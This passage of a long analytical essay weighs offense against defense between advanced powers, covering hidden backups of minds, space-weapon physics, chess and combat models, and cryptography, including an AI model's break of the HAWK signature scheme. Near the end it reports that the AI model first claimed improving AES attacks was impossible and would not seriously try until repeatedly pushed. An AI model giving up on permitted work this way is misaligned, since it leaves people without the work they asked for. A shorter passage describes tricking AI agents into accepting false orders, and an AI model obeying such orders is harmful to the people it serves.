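Sharing works well against thieves and mild attacks but badly against an enemy that can destroy most of the sites. A power could compensate by adding sites. If any three of 100 sites were enough to recover the data, for example, it would survive the heaviest attack in the table about 99.8 percent of the time, but a thief could steal the three shares from any of the 100 sites.

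In secret sharing, each share is as large as the secret, so splitting a 2-terabyte mind five ways takes 10 terabytes. It is more efficient to encrypt the mind, store copies of the encrypted file widely, and split only the short key. Either way, secret sharing protects a mind only in storage. To run the mind, someone has to bring enough shares together, and a thief can wait until then to steal it.

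### Hidden copies

An attacker must search for a hidden copy, much as it must search for a missile submarine. A storage device can be much smaller than a missile and needs no power while idle, so it could lie under a desert or inside an ordinary building for years.

It is hard to keep a hidden backup site up to date without revealing it. Suppose each visit or two-way message has a 1 in 1,000 chance of revealing the site. Daily updates would give an attacker about a 31 percent chance of finding it within a year, compared with 5 percent for weekly updates and 1.2 percent for monthly ones. The site could instead receive an encrypted broadcast without replying, which would reveal much less, but its owner would then not know whether the updates had arrived or whether the site still existed.

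Old copies would lose less of their value at technological maturity, because they would be missing few new inventions. They would still lack recent information about the war, such as which codes the enemy had stolen.

A dormant copy also needs something to wake it, which raises the same problems as ordering a nuclear launch. An attacker can jam the order, and a false alarm could set off an automatic trigger and expose every hidden copy at once.

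### Which attacks dispersal defeats

Dispersal is most effective against extermination, because the attacker has to destroy every copy. The defender needs some storage and a hiding place to add a site, while the attacker may have to search a whole continent to find it. The cost ratio for this objective could strongly favor defense, especially if the defender spreads its copies over astronomical distances.

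A victorious rival would have plenty of time to search. Suppose 100 hidden copies remain and the rival has a 1 percent chance of finding each one in any given year. It has almost no chance of finding all of them within a century, but a slightly better than even chance within five centuries. For the defeated power to recover, the copies would also have to rebuild, and building a factory or a power plant would help the rival find them.

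Dispersal does much less to stop a rival from seizing resources. If an attacker captures a power's mines, solar farms and factories, the power's thousand backups may all survive but have no resources left. A power cannot back up land or sunlight, and having more copies of itself does not make its mines harder to capture. Spreading factories out makes them harder to capture in one attack, but each factory then needs its own defenses.

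Coercion may become easier as copies multiply, since a thief has more chances to steal one and hold it hostage. The threat works only if the owner cares what happens to the stolen copy. In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010), Shulman argued that groups of copies with shared goals might readily sacrifice individual members for the group. Such a group would be hard to blackmail with one stolen copy, though a rival could still threaten its factories. A power that also valued human beings could still be coerced by threats to them, because it could not restore them from a backup.

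## Calculations from the limits of physics

How well dispersal protects a power depends on what weapons can do from far away, which physics limits. No technology can outrun light, focus a beam more tightly than diffraction allows, or make armor stronger than its chemical bonds. These limits will be the same at technological maturity as they are now. Writers starting from the same physics have reached opposite conclusions about whether it favors offense or defense.

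### The argument that physics favors offense

Seth Herd's essay *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* (2024) is about rivals who each control a superhuman AI. Herd argues briefly that whoever attacks first probably wins, because explosions are harder to stop than to set off by surprise. One reader replied that only biotechnology comes close to favoring attackers that much.

The weakness of solid matter supports Herd. In a 2023 interview with 80,000 Hours, Anders Sandberg, who studies the physical limits of advanced civilizations, said that the bonds in diamond are already close to the strongest that chemistry allows. Breaking all the bonds in a kilogram of diamond takes about 60 megajoules. Splitting every atom in a kilogram of uranium releases about 80 million megajoules, enough to vaporize 1,300 tonnes of diamond. Better materials cannot make up a difference that large, and no material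 stays solid at the temperature of a nuclear fireball.

Fast projectiles don't need explosives. A projectile's kinetic energy per kilogram is half the square of its speed. At 10 kilometers per second, that is 50 megajoules, or about twelve times the energy in a kilogram of TNT. At 90 percent of the speed of light, where the formula needs a correction for relativity, one kilogram carries as much energy as a 28-megaton bomb.

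A very advanced attacker would have enough energy to destroy a planet. Pulling all of Earth's matter apart would take about 2.5 × 10³² joules (its gravitational binding energy), which the Sun gives off in about a week. If all the Sun's light fell on the oceans, they would boil away in about ten seconds.

An attacker can gather this energy without having to withstand it, because its collectors could cover a huge area, with each one handling no more than ordinary sunlight. The beams would become dangerous only where they met, and the defender would have to absorb all of their energy there.

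Physics limits attackers too. Herd suggests that a superintelligent attacker might make the Sun go nova. Blowing the Sun apart would take as much energy as it puts out in tens of millions of years, so the attacker would have to find a way to make it explode by itself, and nobody knows of one.

### How far a laser can reach

A laser beam spreads as it travels, however good its mirror is. This is diffraction, and it makes the radius of the spot on the target about

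1.22 × wavelength × distance / mirror diameter

A 10-meter mirror can focus infrared light with a wavelength of 1 micrometer to a spot with a radius of 12 centimeters at 1,000 kilometers. At one astronomical unit (AU), the distance from the Earth to the Sun, the radius is 18 kilometers, so the same power is spread over an area 22 billion times larger.

A laser's range grows in proportion to the width of its mirror. *Directed Energy Missions for Planetary Defense* (2016) considers a spacecraft that pushes a comet off course by boiling its surface with a 35-kilowatt laser. The spacecraft could do this from about 125 kilometers away with an array 4.5 meters wide, but only from 28 kilometers with a 1-meter array.

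Hibberd (2024), in *Minimum Safe Distances for DE-STAR Space Lasers*, calculated how far away a much larger array would have to be to pose no danger to Earth. The proposed array is a solar-powered square 10 kilometers on a side, made of many small lasers that act together like one large mirror. Near Earth it would produce 70 gigawatts. For its beam to reach Earth at less than a tenth the strength of sunlight, the array would have to be at least 30 to 40 AU away, about as far as Neptune or farther. An array using ultraviolet light might have to be more than 70 AU away.

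That standard is very cautious, since sunlight itself does no damage. Today's laser weapons reach 10 megawatts per square meter only at short range, by focusing 100 kilowatts on a spot 11 centimeters wide. By Hibberd's formula, the array could deliver the same intensity from nearly 2 AU away, enough to burn a stationary target in space if nothing blocked the beam.

### How far a target can move

An attacker sees its target where it was when the light left it, and the shot takes as long to reach the target as the light took to arrive. A target that accelerates steadily during this round trip moves half its acceleration times the square of the round-trip time. The table uses an acceleration of 0.1 meters per second squared, about 1 percent of Earth's gravity.

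| Distance to the target | Round trip of light | Spot radius from a 10-meter mirror | How far the target can move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 km | 0.007 seconds | 12 cm | 0.002 mm |
| The Moon's distance | 2.6 seconds | 47 m | 33 cm |
| 1 AU | 1,000 seconds | 18 km | 50 km |
| 30 AU | 8.3 hours | 550 km | 45,000 km |

A target no farther away than the Moon cannot leave the beam before the light arrives, but one at 1 AU can be well outside it. A larger mirror makes the spot brighter but also smaller, so the attacker needs more shots to cover the area where the target could be. For a given acceleration, that area grows with the fourth power of the distance, so doubling the distance takes 16 times as much energy to be sure of a hit.

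Dodging a distant attacker takes very little fuel, but the amount rises as the range shortens, until evasion is close to impossible. To be a kilometer from where an attacker 1 AU away expects it, a target has to change its velocity by 1 meter per second every 1,000 seconds. Over a year these changes add up to more than 30 kilometers per second, over three times what a rocket needs to reach orbit. Against an attacker one light-year away, one change of 1 meter per second every two years moves the target 63,000 kilometers.

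### Millidge's war between two galaxies

In November 2025 the AI researcher Beren Millidge used these limits to analyze a war between two equal civilizations with complete technology. Each civilization controls all the energy of its own galaxy, the galaxies are 2.5 million light-years apart, and nothing travels faster than light. Millidge found that defense has a strong advantage if the defender has prepared. Rob Wiblin presented the analysis for 80,000 Hours in 2026.

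The attacker has three kinds of weapon. The first is a laser that combines the output of many stars and delivers about 10³⁵ watts, enough to supply Earth's binding energy in about 2.5 milliseconds, although Wiblin gives a few microseconds. The beam arrives without warning, but the attacker has to aim it using information that will be 5 million years old when the beam hits. The attacker can predict the positions of stars and planets that far ahead, but not those of habitats that change course at random.

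Space-Warfare-Analysis' *Is space warfare really defense-dominant?*, an unsigned critique, argues that diffraction would spread the beam far more than Millidge assumes. The formula supports this objection, since even mirrors 1,000 kilometers wide would produce a spot with a radius of 29 million kilometers. Reducing that radius to 300 kilometers would take an array nearly 100 million kilometers across. The critique's figure of 100 AU or more is too high for this wavelength.

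However, diffraction wouldn't protect a planet from a weapon this powerful. Even spread over the larger spot, the beam would be 28 billion times as intense as sunlight, and Earth would receive its gravitational binding energy in about 14 hours. The critique also rejects Millidge's idea of sheltering behind a black hole, because the black hole's gravity can focus passing light onto objects behind it.

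The second weapon is a projectile moving at close to the speed of light. Unlike a beam, it can locate its target as it approaches and steer toward it. But at 90 percent of light speed, it would take about 280,000 years longer than light to cross between the galaxies, so a defender who saw the launch would have that long to prepare.

The defender only has to make the projectile miss, not destroy it. Suppose the first light the defender sees from the projectile left it one light-year away. By the time that light arrives, the projectile has covered 90 percent of the distance. A laser beam fired at once meets it about 21 days before impact. At that point, changing its sideways speed by just over 5 meters per second makes it miss by 10,000 kilometers.

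Even if the defender could push only with the pressure of light, this would take about 4 billion joules for each kilogram of the projectile, or one thirty-millionth of the energy it carries. Diffraction removes most of that advantage, because a beam from a 1,000-kilometer mirror would have a radius of about 600 meters by then, and a projectile with a radius of 1 meter would catch only 1/370,000 of the light. The defender would still use only about 1/85 as much energy as the attacker. Boiling material off the projectile's surface pushes it much harder than light does, which could restore much of the advantage.

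Space-Warfare-Analysis objects that deflecting a projectile takes a lot of energy, and estimates about 10²⁰ joules for one of a million tonnes. But at 90 percent of light speed, that projectile would carry about a million times as much energy, so the estimate supports Millidge.

Early warning matters more to the defender than energy. If the defender first sees the projectile from one light-hour away, the laser beam reaches it only three and a half minutes before impact and has to change its velocity by nearly 50 kilometers per second. A defender therefore needs sensors far outside the region it wants to protect. The projectile can also steer back toward its target until it runs out of fuel, and an attacker could send enough projectiles at once to overwhelm the lasers.

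Dust offers a second defense that requires few resources. A collision with a one-milligram grain at 90 percent of light speed releases as much energy as 28 tonnes of TNT. Millidge suggests that defenders could spread clouds of dust along likely approach routes. Sandberg thinks dust may limit how fast any spacecraft can travel, since no shield made of ordinary matter could withstand such collisions above a certain speed.

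The third weapon is an invasion fleet, which has to slow down before it can capture anything. A ship arriving at 10 percent of light speed, with exhaust leaving at 3 percent, would need 27 kilograms of fuel to stop each kilogram it delivers, and it would have to point a bright exhaust at the defender while braking. Magnetic sails could brake against the thin gas in space without using fuel, as the critique notes, but they would also give off radiation that the defender could see.

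Millidge concludes that an attacker would almost certainly spend more on such a war than it could gain by winning. An attacker that wanted to destroy its rival for ideological reasons might still fight.

### Is the defender's advantage built into the assumptions?

Space-Warfare-Analysis calls Millidge's reasoning circular because it assumes the two sides are equal. This objection matters little here because the question is about equal powers. It matters more that the defender has already spread out before the first shot.

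Spreading out makes energy collection less efficient, because the best place to collect energy is close to a star, in orbits that an attacker can predict. It also slows thinking, since minds scattered over light-years take years to exchange messages. If a power gave up half its output to stay dispersed, it would be losing that half to defense even in a century when nobody attacked. A rival that stayed concentrated would have twice as much energy for weapons, but it would be an easy target for retaliation.

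Spreading out doesn't hide a civilization either. The critique points out that the same amount of activity gives off the same amount of waste heat, whether it happens in one place or a billion. A distant attacker could see that heat, but the attacker's information would still be millions of years out of date.

### Targets that cannot dodge

*Colder Wars*, an essay by the pseudonymous writer Gwern, reaches the opposite conclusion by treating planets as the targets. It argues that space warfare would favor attackers even more than nuclear warfare does, and that first strikes would be almost certain. An attacker could approach from any direction and throw asteroids, comets or small moons at a planet whose position it could predict centuries ahead.

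Such an attack would release far more energy than the attacker supplies, because gravity accelerates the body as it falls toward the Sun. Suppose a body with the mass of Halley's Comet, about 2 × 10¹⁴ kilograms, circles the Sun at 40 AU. Slowing it by 3.7 kilometers per second would send it down to Earth's orbit. This would take at least 7 megajoules of energy per kilogram, but the body would hit Earth with about 130 megajoules per kilogram. The impact would release as much energy as 6 million one-megaton bombs.

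But the body takes 46 years to fall. With 20 years left, a defender could make it miss with a sideways push of about 1.6 centimeters per second, more than 200,000 times smaller than the attacker's push. *Assessing the Risks of Dual-Use SSSB Deflection*, an essay about the military use of technology for moving asteroids and comets, likewise argues that the defender can send the object anywhere except the target, and that the object approaches too slowly for the attack to be a surprise.

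Gwern answers that the attacker could put lasers on the asteroid to shoot down anything the defender sends. Even if those lasers lost every exchange, the attack would succeed if the asteroid survived until impact, whereas the defender would have to stop it completely. Gwern also argues that shattering a fast object does little good, because all its mass keeps coming. That is true if it shatters just before impact, but not if it breaks up early. If the fragments drifted apart at 10 meters per second for 21 days, only about one in eight would hit Earth.

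The conclusion of *Colder Wars* sounds more certain about the balance between offense and defense than the rest of the essay does. Gwern accepts that a planet's defenders can dig hundreds of meters down, use the oceans to absorb waste heat, and build larger lasers than any fleet could carry, but leaves open whether these advantages would defeat a defended asteroid.

Its argument about retaliation does not depend on who would win that fight. An asteroid from the victim's own outer solar system would not reveal who sent it, so the victim might not know whom to punish, as with a biological attack.

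### Distance and information

Sandberg's account helps explain why these writers disagree. In the 80,000 Hours interview, he said that distance makes people safer if they can move. A missile fired at Mars takes months to arrive, so people there have time to get out of the way. In Earth orbit, where everything is close together, lasers, missiles and debris are very dangerous.

Sandberg does not expect safety to increase steadily with distance. Better propulsion might make a whole solar system easy to cross, putting rivals within it in danger again, while rivals in different parts of a galaxy might still be too far apart to fight. He calculated that a laser powered by all of a star's light could boil away planets many light-years distant. It would be nearly useless against a spacecraft that moved at random.

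The table compares three distances, assuming the target can change its velocity by 1 kilometer per second just after the attacker last sees it. The last column shows how intense the beam would be if the attacker spread its full power over every place the target might be.

| Distance between rivals | Attacker's power | Distance the target may have moved | Beam intensity compared with sunlight on Earth |
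|---|---|---|---|
| 1 AU | All the Sun's output | 1,000 km | 90 billion times |
| 10 light-years | All the Sun's output | 4 AU | One-fifth |
| 2.5 million light-years | 10³⁵ watts | 17 light-years | One-thousandth |

Within one solar system, an attacker with this much power doesn't need to know where the target has gone. At 10 light-years, the same beam is too weak to do harm. At the distance in Millidge's example, even 260 million times as much power isn't enough. None of these distances would protect a planet, because it can't change its velocity by 1 kilometer per second.

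The cases for offense and defense can both be right about the physics because they assume different targets. The case for offense assumes fixed, concentrated targets that the attacker can reach quickly, and the case for defense assumes scattered, moving ones very far away. Wiblin accepts this when he says that humanity is as vulnerable as it could be on a single planet with a predictable orbit.

Sandberg describes an underlying trade-off between information and energy. An attacker that knows a target's location to within a meter can use a small charge. If it knows the location only to within a kilometer, its explosion has to fill a billion times the volume. Sandberg is therefore less worried about huge explosions than about computer viruses and persuasive ideas, which do damage with very little energy. Encryption can keep a target's location secret, since breaking a strong cipher by trying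 every key would take an impossible amount of energy, but it can't hide the target from a telescope.

One comment on *Why a Mars colony would lead to a first strike situation* argues that striking first would give no advantage in a war between planets, because the distance would let the defender see attacking ships days or months ahead. The commenter makes a possible exception for weapons that travel at nearly the speed of light.

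### Rivals on one planet

No two places on Earth's surface are more than about 20,000 kilometers apart, which light covers in 0.07 seconds. A truck driving at 60 kilometers per hour moves 11 centimeters while light makes the round trip to a satellite 1,000 kilometers away. The truck can try to escape a missile that takes half an hour to arrive, but not a laser that is tracking it. Millidge's main reason for favoring defense therefore doesn't apply to two powers on the same planet.

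The Earth's curvature gives surface targets some protection from lasers. A laser 10 meters above level ground can't hit anything on the surface more than about 11 kilometers away. To reach farther, an attacker has to put lasers or mirrors on aircraft or satellites. Satellites follow predictable orbits and can't carry much armor. If both powers had lasers in orbit, each could destroy the other's within seconds, which would create the same kind of first-strike advantage as Gubrud's mixed forces.

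Rock is a much better shield than armor because a defender can put an enormous amount of it in the way. Boiling a kilogram of rock takes roughly 15 megajoules. A 70-gigawatt laser would need about two days to boil a shaft 20 meters wide through a kilometer of rock, and longer in practice because vapor and molten rock would block the beam. Machines can dig a tunnel with less than a hundredth of the energy per kilogram that boiling takes. The defender therefore has the physical advantage in the narrow task of keeping something deep underground intact.

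A power cannot put everything underground. Solar farms need sunlight, ports need the sea, and buried factories must shed heat, which can reveal their location to an attacker. These targets are fixed, concentrated and close to the enemy, as the case for offense assumes. Two powers on one planet might therefore each be able to destroy the other's surface industry but not its deepest shelters.

Neither power would gain from using the largest energies in these calculations while both depended on the same planet, because boiling the oceans would destroy the attacker's industry too. That restraint would weaken if one of them moved its industry into space. Earth receives about one part in 2 billion of the Sun's light. A power that collected a millionth of the Sun's output would have over 2,000 times as much energy as all the sunlight that reaches Earth, and a rival still on Earth could not move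 the planet to avoid an attack.

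## Whether intelligence still matters when technology is equal

If two rivals' technology has reached the limits of physics, they may differ only in how much matter and energy each controls and where each is located. On this view, physical law alone fixes the offense-defense balance at maturity, and greater intelligence gives no advantage. Millidge's *Space Warfare Seems Mostly Defense Dominant* comes close to this position. In its scenario of a war between two equal galaxies, the outcome depends mainly on how much mass and energy attack and defense would use. But Millidge makes an exception for mistakes, since an attacker could cripple a careless defender, and could use few resources to destroy an inexperienced one with a first strike.

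Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* argues that if physics favors the defender, whoever holds territory when technology matures could keep it indefinitely, because no later invention would remove that advantage. It adds that much better prediction would make leaders less likely to lose power by mistake.

Paul Christiano's *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019) considers a similar idea that does not depend on maturity. As an approximation, any strategy that gains one group influence over the long-term future should work about as well for another group of the same size, so a group's influence depends on its resources. Christiano lists 11 ways this could fail, and some would apply even to rivals with identical weapons. For example, a group with 1 percent of the world's power might threaten to destroy everything unless it gets half. Those with the other 99 percent can't copy that strategy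 if they care whether the world survives.

### What a lead in intelligence is worth

*Unpacking the dynamics of AGI conflict*, an essay on war between advanced AIs, asks how many extra drones the less intelligent of two AIs would need to win an air battle. A small lead in intelligence might make up for a large shortage of resources in some contests, while in others the side with more resources might nearly always win.

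The essay gives no figures, but Lanchester's square law, a classic model of combat, does. In battles where every unit can fire at any enemy unit, the law defines a force's strength as the effectiveness of each unit times the square of the number of units. If better tactics make each drone 50 percent more effective, the other side can compensate with 22 percent more drones. A force outnumbered two to one needs drones four times as effective to match its enemy. Numbers therefore matter more than skill, unless the smarter side can use its skill to keep part of the enemy's force out of the battle.

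Intelligence counts for much more in chess. Both players have the same pieces and know all the rules, yet a much better player almost always wins. About a decade ago, the best chess program was roughly even with a typical grandmaster in fast games when it started without a knight. By early 2025, programs were close to even when they started without their queen. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) estimates that a missing knight is about three times as large a handicap as a missing pawn, and a missing queen about eight times.

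These handicaps reflect a very large gap in ability. A program that gave up its queen against an equally strong program would lose. From the normal starting position, the best programs draw with each other so often that tournament organizers make them start from unbalanced positions. Chess therefore suggests that intelligence can matter a great deal when players are unequal but very little when they are equal. But if small leads are worth a lot in war, two powers would have to be very closely matched to count as equal.

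*Unpacking the dynamics of AGI conflict* argues that an attacker can also choose the contest. If each of 50 kinds of attack had an independent 5 percent chance of favoring offense, the chance that at least one did would be 92 percent. Likewise, a slightly smarter power could look for the contest that most rewards intelligence and use what it wins there to gain an advantage elsewhere. The essay concludes that someone probably has to act first and stop others from building advanced AI, especially if the decisive weapon is cheap or easy to build in secret.

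One reader of the essay objected that Russia could choose among many ways to attack Ukraine but still failed to conquer it. The essay also mentions German submarines in the First World War, which badly disrupted Allied shipping, although winning at sea would not have won the war.

### The cost of trying every key

Encryption is a good test of the physical-law thesis because the attacker can know everything about a cipher except its key. A 256-bit key is a string of 256 zeros and ones, so there are 2²⁵⁶ possible keys, or about 1.16 × 10⁷⁷.

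Physics sets a minimum price for trying them all on an ordinary computer. Landauer's principle is that erasing one bit of information takes at least k × T × ln 2 joules, where T is the temperature in kelvin and k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³. At 3 kelvin, roughly the temperature of deep space, this is 2.87 × 10⁻²³ joules. If each key cost only that much to try, the total would be

1.16 × 10⁷⁷ × 2.87 × 10⁻²³ ≈ 3.3 × 10⁵⁴ joules

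This is about 27 billion times the energy the Sun will give off in its lifetime. The defender uses almost no energy, and each bit it adds to the key doubles the attacker's work. Few conflicts of any kind require so much more effort from the attacker than from the defender.

Landauer's limit applies only to erasing information, so a reversible computer, which never erases anything, could in theory use much less energy. But at 10³⁰ keys per second, it would still need about 4 × 10³⁹ years to try every key.

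Quantum computers are a more important exception. Grover's algorithm, a quantum search method, needs only about 2¹²⁸ steps to find a 256-bit key. At 2.87 × 10⁻²³ joules per step, that would take about as much energy as a two-megaton bomb releases, though a real machine would use far more. At a billion steps per second, the search would take about 10²² years, and using a million machines would make it only a thousand times faster. The defender can restore the original margin by doubling the length of the key.

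The larger weakness in the argument is that nobody has proved an attacker must search for the key. Physics limits how fast an attacker can guess, but there may be a mathematical shortcut. A general proof that ciphers like this stay hard to break as their keys get longer would also prove P ≠ NP, a famous unproven conjecture in computer science.

### A shortcut found by AI

In July 2026 Anthropic announced that one of its AI models had found such a shortcut in HAWK, a proposed system for digital signatures. Digital signatures let anyone check that a message came from the holder of a secret key. HAWK was a candidate for a US standard meant to resist quantum computers. Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026) explains that HAWK disguised a lattice, a very regular grid of points in many dimensions, by transforming it. An attacker had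 to work out how the disguised lattice matched the original.

HAWK had survived two years of expert review. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that its Claude Mythos Preview model found a symmetry in HAWK's lattice that nobody had exploited. The work took 60 hours and cost about $100,000. The researcher who supervised the model was not an expert on lattices and gave it mostly nontechnical guidance.

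The table combines Anthropic's figures for the smallest version of HAWK with estimates for the larger ones from *Beyond LWE* (2026), a paper on lattice cryptography.

| Version | Estimated steps to find the key before | After | Reduction in work |
|---|---|---|---|
| HAWK-256 | 2⁶⁴ | 2³⁸ | 67 million times |
| HAWK-512 | 2¹⁵⁰ | 2¹⁰⁸ | 4.4 trillion times |
| HAWK-1024 | 2²⁸⁸ | 2¹⁸² | 8 × 10³¹ times |

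Anthropic describes this as cutting HAWK's key strength in half. More precisely, the attack halves the dimension of the problem an attacker must solve, and the exponents in the table fall by 28 to 41 percent.

At the energy limit of 2.87 × 10⁻²³ joules per step, the attack cuts the minimum energy needed to break HAWK-512 from 4 × 10²² joules, about 65 years of the world's current energy use, to about 9 billion joules, the energy in 280 liters of gasoline. Today's computers use so much more energy per step that HAWK-512 is still impractical to break, but breaking it might be practical for a power at technological maturity.

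HAWK's designers withdrew it on July 29, according to *Provable Subexponential Algorithms for NIST Third-Round Lattice Families* (2026). Larger keys would have made it secure again, but also too inefficient to compete with other systems.

The case is weaker evidence that a lead in intelligence gives a lasting advantage. Leiden University reports that two human researchers were a modest step from the attack, and that another person reached similar results later the same week. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), a cryptographer's blog post, says the attack used well-known tools and no fundamentally new mathematics. Two equal powers would probably find the same shortcut at about the same time. Even a few days' lead could be dangerous, though, if it let one power forge the other's military orders.

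The same model made much less progress against AES, the standard cipher for encrypting data. AES-128 scrambles data in 10 rounds, and the model found a way to attack a weakened 7-round version 200 to 800 times faster than earlier attacks. The new attack doesn't affect the full cipher, and even against the weakened version it would take about 2⁸⁹ operations, and the attacker would first have to get the defender to encrypt 2¹⁰⁵ messages of the attacker's choice.

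*Some notes about Anthropic's new results* explains why ciphers such as AES may hold up better than public-key systems, which include digital signatures. Public-key systems need a neat mathematical structure with a hidden trapdoor, and that structure may contain shortcuts, while the designers of an ordinary cipher can make it as messy as they like. A power that can deliver secret keys to its bases in advance could use ordinary ciphers and rely much less on public-key systems.

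### A cipher that intelligence cannot break

The one-time pad is secure against an attacker with unlimited intelligence and computing power. The sender and receiver share a random key as long as the message and use it only once. Suppose the message is the digit 4 and the key is 9. The sender adds them and keeps the last digit of 13, which is 3. An attacker who intercepts the 3 learns nothing about the message, because every possible digit matches exactly one key (a 7, for example, matches a key of 6) and all ten keys are equally likely. Claude Shannon published the general proof in 1949.

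The drawback is that someone has to deliver and guard a key as long as all the secret messages that will ever be sent. Sending a 2-terabyte AI model uses up 2 terabytes of key. The proof also covers only secrecy. An attacker can still jam the transmission, steal the key, or bribe someone who has read the message.

### Deception and subversion

When two powers have equal technology, each knows what the other could build, but not what it has built or where. A power can keep some of these secrets even from a much more intelligent enemy. If a defender places a command post at random in one of ten identical bunkers, and the attacker can destroy only one, the attack has a 10 percent chance of success however intelligent the attacker is. But if the defender uses a favorite bunker 30 percent of the time, an attacker that notices the habit can raise its chance to 30 percent.

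A power can't choose everything at random, since a port has to be on the coast and a mine has to be where the ore is. Secrecy also conflicts with deterrence. A power with 3,000 hidden interceptors might defeat a rival that expected 1,000, but the rival might not have attacked if it had known the real number. Hidden weapons can therefore make a war more likely even if they help the defender win it.

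An attacker could also try to turn the other side's people or AI agents against it. Christiano notes that if an AI's goal is to do whatever a particular person wants, a rival can redirect the AI by changing that person's mind. The person could avoid manipulation by cutting off nearly all outside contact, but few people would accept that.

In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, Barak and Edelman doubt that greater intelligence helps much with persuasion, pointing out how hard it is to talk a dog into giving up a bone. But an attacker might only need to trick an agent into accepting a false order, not persuade it to give up something it wants.

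Dividing authority limits the damage a subverted agent can do. If a rival has independently subverted one agent in 1,000, and every launch needs the approval of three agents chosen at random, the chance that all three are working for the rival is about one in a billion. This protection disappears if the agents are copies of one mind and the same trick works on all of them.

### Prediction and planning

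A more intelligent power might gain an advantage from better prediction, but chaos limits how far ahead anyone can predict. AI Impacts' *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* calculates this limit for a ball bouncing among three round bumpers, each 2 centimeters in radius and 5 centimeters apart. Uncertainty about the ball's position grows about fivefold with each bounce. An error the width of an atom, 10⁻¹⁰ meters, grows to 2.4 centimeters after 12 bounces, so nobody can tell which bumper the ball will hit next. Measuring a thousand times more precisely adds only about four bounces to a forecast, and quantum mechanics limits how precise the measurements can be.

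*Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* replies that a planner can often control a chaotic system or avoid it. For example, a double pendulum normally moves chaotically, but rapid vibration can hold it upright. AI Impacts makes a similar point about professional pinball players, who catch the ball and aim it at ramps where its path is predictable. In war, a power might likewise prefer plans that work in any weather to plans that depend on a forecast.

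Barak and Edelman think chaos makes extra intelligence much less useful for long-term strategy than for engineering. They cite Swedish data in which the heads of large companies scored lower than doctors on army tests but earned about three times as much. This is weak evidence about superintelligence, because the differences among people are small and pay depends on many other things. But if they are right, a slight lead in intelligence would be less dangerous than *Unpacking the dynamics of AGI conflict* suggests.

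That essay speculates that superintelligent powers might work out the whole sequence of weapons and countermeasures in advance. They might never build missile submarines, for instance, if they foresaw the sensors that would find them. But no power could examine every plan. If it had 100 sites and could defend each in one of ten ways, there would be 10¹⁰⁰ combinations, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Two equally intelligent powers would have to search selectively, and one might, by luck, find a winning plan that the other had missed.

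### Would a power know it had reached maturity?

A long period without discoveries would not prove that nothing was left to discover. If major inventions arrived at random at an average rate of three per century, any given century would have about a 5 percent chance of producing none. The last discoveries might also be the hardest, and so take the longest to find.

Intelligent searchers can also give up too early. Anthropic reports that in the first runs on AES, Claude said that improving on existing attacks was impossible and would not seriously try. It found the improvement only after a researcher repeatedly told it to look for new ideas.

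A power can see how much room for improvement remains in its lasers by comparing them with the diffraction limit, and in its computers by comparing them with Landauer's limit. It has no similar limit to measure its ciphers, deception or military plans against. These comparisons also assume that current physics is right, and Millidge says the outcome can't be predicted if something like faster-than-light travel turns out to be possible.

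A power also can't see its rival's secret discoveries. Two powers could better estimate how much was left to discover by comparing lists of everything they had found, much as two teams can estimate how many flaws remain in a program from the overlap in their results. If the lists matched almost exactly, there might be little left to find, although two AIs that searched in the same way could have missed the same things. But each power would have a strong reason to leave its best weapon off its list.
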